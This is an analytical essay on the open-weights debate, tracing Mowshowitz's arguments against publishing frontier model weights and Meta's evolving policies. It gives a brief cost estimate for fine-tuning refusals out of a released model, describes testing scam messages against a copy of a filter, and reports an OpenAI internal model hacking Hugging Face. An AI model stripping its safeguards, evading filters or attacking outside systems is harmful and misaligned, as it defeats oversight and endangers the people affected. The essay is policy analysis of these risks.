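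Scarce power would still slow developers trying to build the most capable model, because they need compute for experiments as well as the final training run. But it would do almost nothing to stop people from running or modifying a model whose weights are public. The 405B runs on one server with eight GPUs, which together draw 5.6 kilowatts. Fine-tuning the 70B on 100 million tokens, a generous amount for removing its refusals, takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the formula above. That is 1/150,000 of the compute used in its original training, and requires roughly 29 GPU-hours and 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity for the GPUs.

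Even if nobody publishes the weights, scarce energy only temporarily limits who can train a given model. Suppose a new model needs a gigawatt for its training run. With algorithms becoming six times as efficient each year, someone else could match it in the same training time with about 167 MW a year later and 28 MW the year after that. A government relying on scarce energy would have perhaps two years in which only a few visible sites could produce such a model.

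## Mowshowitz's case against opening future frontier models

Mowshowitz thought it was reasonable for Meta to publish the 8B and 70B models. He put their existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control of its future) at "essentially epsilon", meaning close to zero, and called the release a normal business decision. He cared about it only because of what Meta might do next. In his view, everyone sensible in this debate accepted some open models but disagreed about how capable those models could safely become.

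### The risk he was willing to take

Mowshowitz was less sure that Meta's unfinished 400B model would be safe to open. He classed it as a "4-level" model, meaning about as capable as GPT-4. He thought publishing such a model's weights was between 99% and 99.9% likely to be safe if the alternative was that nobody ever opened a 4-level model, and more than 99.9% likely to be safe if other developers would open similar models anyway.

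The first comparison covers everything that follows from making GPT-4's abilities freely available, while the second covers only what Meta's release adds to that. If a rival is about to publish a similar model, people who want to misuse one will have it either way. A company deciding about one model would naturally use the second comparison, but it is a poor basis for a general rule because every developer could point to the others and call its own release harmless.

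Mowshowitz didn't define the harm he was estimating, which makes the numbers hard to use. Covid killed around 30 million people, according to *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, an essay estimating the biological risk from open models. If he meant another pandemic that deadly, a 0.1% to 1% chance would mean 30,000 to 300,000 expected deaths. If he meant human extinction, the same chance would mean at least 8 million. He thought the existential part of the risk was especially low, so he probably meant smaller harms.

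His figures also leave out indirect harm, which he thought was the larger danger. He expected OpenAI and others to rush out their own models to stay ahead of Meta, perhaps skimping on safety checks. He also expected developers everywhere to use the 400B model to build stronger ones.

Mowshowitz's doubts about direct harm began with the next generation, Llama 4. He had named it as the release that concerned him when Llama 2 came out in 2023, and it still concerned him a year later. He thought opening it would probably be fine, but he wasn't confident.

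### The argument from Llama 3 to a dangerous model

Mowshowitz's argument has four premises:

- Meta treats safety as a property of a deployment, meaning a particular product with its own filters and rules.
- People who can alter the weights can discard the safeguards.
- Nobody can recall a model after its release.
- Some future model will be dangerous without safeguards.

If all four are true and Meta keeps opening its best models, it will eventually publish a dangerous one and be unable to take it back.

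Mowshowitz granted that Meta might have developed Llama 3 responsibly for use on its own servers, the way OpenAI runs GPT-4, and he guessed that Meta's apps were adequately protected. Some users would trick the finished model with clever prompts, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't prevent that either. He assumed "there is no plan" for people willing to retrain the model, beyond hoping that its full abilities weren't very dangerous.

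Meta could reply that safety often depends on how a model is deployed. The same model can write a convincing fake bank email for a fraudster or for a company teaching its staff to spot fraud. The harm depends on who has access, what the operator blocks and how well the target defends itself. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) applies this approach to a closed model. It concludes that Meta's safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", the company's own assistant. That standard is sensible when Meta runs the model and can change the safeguards, but not when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model without the safeguards.

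The most disputed premise is that some future model will be dangerous. Mowshowitz thought many advocates of open weights didn't expect AI to become that capable. He wasn't sure whether he and Zuckerberg disagreed about which abilities would make a release unwise, and he saw this as another reason for Zuckerberg to name a threshold.

A company could accept all four premises and still plan to stop in time, provided its tests would reveal the danger. Mowshowitz discussed such tests in his July 2024 post on the 405B. Meta had reported that the model gave no significant extra help to people planning cyber, chemical or biological attacks. He would count this result only if the testers had used a version without safeguards, and even then only partly, because outsiders would later retrain the model and attach new tools to it. He was more than 99% confident that the 405B was safe enough, but he based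 this on experience with other 4-level models, and he doubted Meta's tests would have caught a problem.

### When attackers and defenders have the same model

Zuckerberg argued that defenders with plenty of computing power would hold off people misusing the models, as long as both sides had similar models. Mowshowitz thought Meta's own social networks were evidence against this. Zuckerberg had said that only a company with Meta's resources could moderate content properly. Mowshowitz disagreed about small communities, which often defend themselves well, but agreed that anything worth attacking on Meta's scale needs an advantage in size and expertise. Publishing the weights gives attackers part of that advantage.

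Mowshowitz reduced the problem to whether judging content is easier than producing it when the attacker chooses where and how to attack. A scammer could use an open model to write a thousand versions of a message, check them against a copy of a public filter, and send only those that pass. The platform must also screen billions of honest messages without blocking many of them by mistake. A filter built on a much stronger model might still recognise the scam, but one built on the same model would probably have a harder time.

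But a platform has advantages even without the better model. Meta can see how old an account is, whom it contacts and how many people have reported it, and can close it. A software company can use AI to search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it. So Zuckerberg's claim is plausible where a defender has private information or can repair the weakness. It is much less convincing for biological attacks, where nobody can screen every attempt. In July 2024 Mowshowitz complained that Zuckerberg had offered no argument that covered threats without a clear defender.

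He also rejected Zuckerberg's comparison with Linux, the open-source operating system. A bank that runs Linux wants its copy to be secure, and the fixes it contributes also protect other users. Someone who runs an AI model to commit fraud has no interest in restoring its refusals. Even honest companies may accept risks to other people to get a more useful model.

Still, Mowshowitz saw some value in learning early if the 400B model exposed weaknesses in email, search or social media, while the damage was limited and people could avoid repeating the mistake.

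### Preventing a release or managing the consequences

Mowshowitz compared a dangerous model to an approaching pandemic. A society can let the disease spread and hope for the best, live with it and try to manage the harm, or suppress it before it takes hold. He thought people had found both hoping and suppression unacceptable for Covid, so they tried to manage it, which "did not go great". For AI, hoping means opening everything and trusting competition to produce a good result, while suppression means stopping sufficiently capable models before anyone releases them.

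Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who supports openness, preferred a form of management, which Mowshowitz understood to mean making sure civilisation could withstand whatever the released AIs could do, starting with control over large amounts of computing power. A rogue AI, or a criminal using one, could then run only a few copies, which would limit the damage.

Mowshowitz thought this was strictly harder than preventing the release, because governments would need the same control over data centres and also have to watch everyone who might run the model. He guessed that monitoring would have to extend to personal computers and even phones, because an AI could spread its work across many small machines. Two Apple desktop computers can now run Muse Spark Open, so controlling data centres would not be enough to control its use.

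His argument works only if prevention succeeds nearly everywhere. If one capable developer outside the agreement publishes its weights, every country has to deal with the consequences anyway. Theft could have the same result. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, calls open weights the mildest of AI's risks, partly because a closed model is only a few terabytes of data, which one employee with access could leak.

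Zuckerberg had made a similar point in July 2024, when he said that American laboratories couldn't keep their models from China. Lennart Heim, whose colleagues had studied how to protect model weights, replied that a thief would keep a stolen model secret, whereas a release gives it to everyone. He added that weights, which take up hundreds of gigabytes, are easier to guard than ideas or code. Mowshowitz agreed that security at the laboratories was poor, but argued that if secrets were impossible to keep, governments should prepare to stop anyone from creating dangerous models.

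Mowshowitz argued that inconvenience prevents a lot of harm, in reply to people who said that misuse would happen even without open models. Many people could already exploit some weakness in society but never think of it, or decide that it would take too much work. A capable AI with no restrictions can come up with the idea and do the work for them.

A commenter on his post suggested a compromise that would require developers to offer an open model through an interface for a time before publishing the weights. Mowshowitz thought this was better than nothing, but a trial with the safeguards in place wouldn't show what happens without them. Meta later did much the same voluntarily with Muse Spark 1.2, keeping it closed for at least nine weeks before releasing the weights. Those weeks could have revealed faults in the model, but not what people would do with an altered copy.

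Neil Chowdhury has proposed a more informative approach, letting selected researchers examine a model's internal workings without putting the weights online. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #179 Part 2* (summer 2026) that this could be a better trade-off when full release would be dangerous, although the weights might still leak.

### How his view of Meta changed

When Meta published the 405B model in July 2024, Mowshowitz expected the direct effects to be good, setting aside America's position relative to China. Critch also praised the release, but warned that the day was approaching when opening a frontier model would be irresponsible.

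Zuckerberg's open letter alarmed Mowshowitz more than the model did. In April, Zuckerberg had sounded to him as if he would open some models and keep others closed. In July, Zuckerberg seemed to offer openness as the answer to everything and didn't mention catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz wrote that he would have considered the release good overall if Zuckerberg had affirmed a reasonable limit, even a distant one. Mowshowitz now expected Meta to keep publishing its models until someone stopped it.

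Meta set out its first written limits in February 2025. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) welcomed the admission that some models might be too dangerous to release as "a refreshing concession", but pointed out that Meta had already promised at an international summit in Seoul to set such thresholds. Mowshowitz was harsher, summarising the policy as a permit that reads "lol, we're Meta".

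Mowshowitz's most important objection was that Meta counted only the dangers its model would uniquely create. If a competitor's closed model could already help someone plan an attack, Meta might say the danger already existed and publish a model with the same ability. But the competitor can watch for such use and cut off the attacker's access. He also complained that Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes left out nuclear weapons and the risks from AI that speeds up its own development.

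Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by a passage in which Meta promised to evaluate models in the way it expected to release them, taking account of how outsiders might change them. He still wanted the company to allow for tools that didn't exist yet, because the weights would remain available after someone invented those tools. Meta's 2026 rewrite dropped the uniqueness test and added loss of control, which answered part of his criticism.

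Mowshowitz was also wrong that Meta would release everything until someone stopped it. Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed, and eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* reports that the company cited safety concerns. Meta may also have had commercial reasons, but no government forced the decision.

By the summer of 2026 Mowshowitz was writing about open frontier models in general, under the heading "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He admitted that the capability needed to make open models dangerous had "proven higher than I expected". He also argued that someone who expects very powerful AI can consistently support open models up to a threshold.

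In the same post, Mowshowitz answered a Wall Street Journal essay in which Zuckerberg again argued that openness protects against concentrated power. He said the whole essay assumed AI would remain a tool, and that by "superintelligence" Zuckerberg meant something like "cool smart glasses". This is a fair criticism of Zuckerberg's optimism, but it doesn't answer his worry about power, since one company's sole control of an AI is more frightening if the AI is extremely capable than if it is mediocre. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes the case for ownership, arguing that only open weights can make an AI truly the user's property.

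Mowshowitz thought that opening dangerous models would leave people less free in the end than withholding them. After a disaster, governments would have to monitor everyone who might be running such a model, whereas withholding it would have required controlling only a few developers. Whether he is right depends on how dangerous the models become and whether those few developers remain under control.

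### Forecasts and events

Llama 4 was a poor test of his fears. Meta released its weights in April 2025, and no catastrophe followed. But Understanding AI recounts that it disappointed users, and that Mowshowitz found it "mid" or "less than mid" on nearly every independent benchmark. He had used the name "Llama 4" to mean a level of ability that Meta didn't reach.

Mowshowitz's forecast about China was partly right. In April 2024 he said Chinese companies would be among the obvious winners if Meta opened the 400B model, because they could use it in products and to train stronger models. By 2026 they had strong open models of their own. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes the models from DeepSeek and Moonshot as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. That summer Mowshowitz wrote that China was generally ahead in open models, naming Moonshot's Kimi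 K3 and GLM-5.2. The White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, and the commerce secretary was discussing with American labs how their open models could match China's.

Llama wasn't necessarily responsible for this success. Arthur Breitman, whom Mowshowitz quoted in 2024, had no doubt that China could produce a model like Llama 3.1 by itself. The lead of Chinese models also weakens the case for restricting Meta alone, since people who want a capable open model can download a Chinese one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out that banning Chinese models in America wouldn't address the risks that most worry his company. He proposes limits on chip exports and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

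Mowshowitz was mostly wrong about the licence. He feared that American companies in many industries would have to pay Meta while foreign competitors ignored the terms. But only companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to request a licence, and few companies have that many. An American bank or carmaker could use Llama for free, like its foreign rivals. His similar worry about the ban on training other models no longer applied once Meta dropped that ban with the 405B model.

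Mowshowitz expected no frightening misuse of the 8B and 70B models, and at most some extra everyday abuse. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research said in July 2024 that most of the AI-assisted attacks he had seen used GPT-4, since attackers usually want the best model available. He thought the 405B might be the first open model they would prefer, because they could remove its refusals and Meta couldn't cut off their access.

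If attackers adopt open models, they could use them as cheap labour to launch many more attacks of familiar kinds, as Mowshowitz's point about inconvenience implies. If good security practice stopped most of those attacks, that would support Zuckerberg's belief that well-run defences can cope.

In the most alarming incident of 2026, a closed model internal to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *AI #181*, Mowshowitz called this incident and what led to it "the thing that matters". Sanfilippo expects the first serious AI disaster to begin the same way, inside a laboratory testing a new model. That is a good reason to regulate closed laboratories, but it doesn't make open models safer. If OpenAI finds that one of its models is dangerous, it can turn the model off.

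Mowshowitz expected that within about a year, open models would match Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding security holes. Developers would have to fix enough software in time or accept the damage, and he predicted some of both.

Biological weapons could do much more harm. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with such weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of the expected deaths come from an added pandemic risk of somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A 0.1% chance of another Covid would account for only 30,000 deaths, so the estimate needs a chance about three times as high or a deadlier disease. The estimate is relative to a world where nobody opens such a model and closed models have good safeguards. As with Mowshowitz's own figures, any one company would add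 less risk if others were going to publish similar models anyway.
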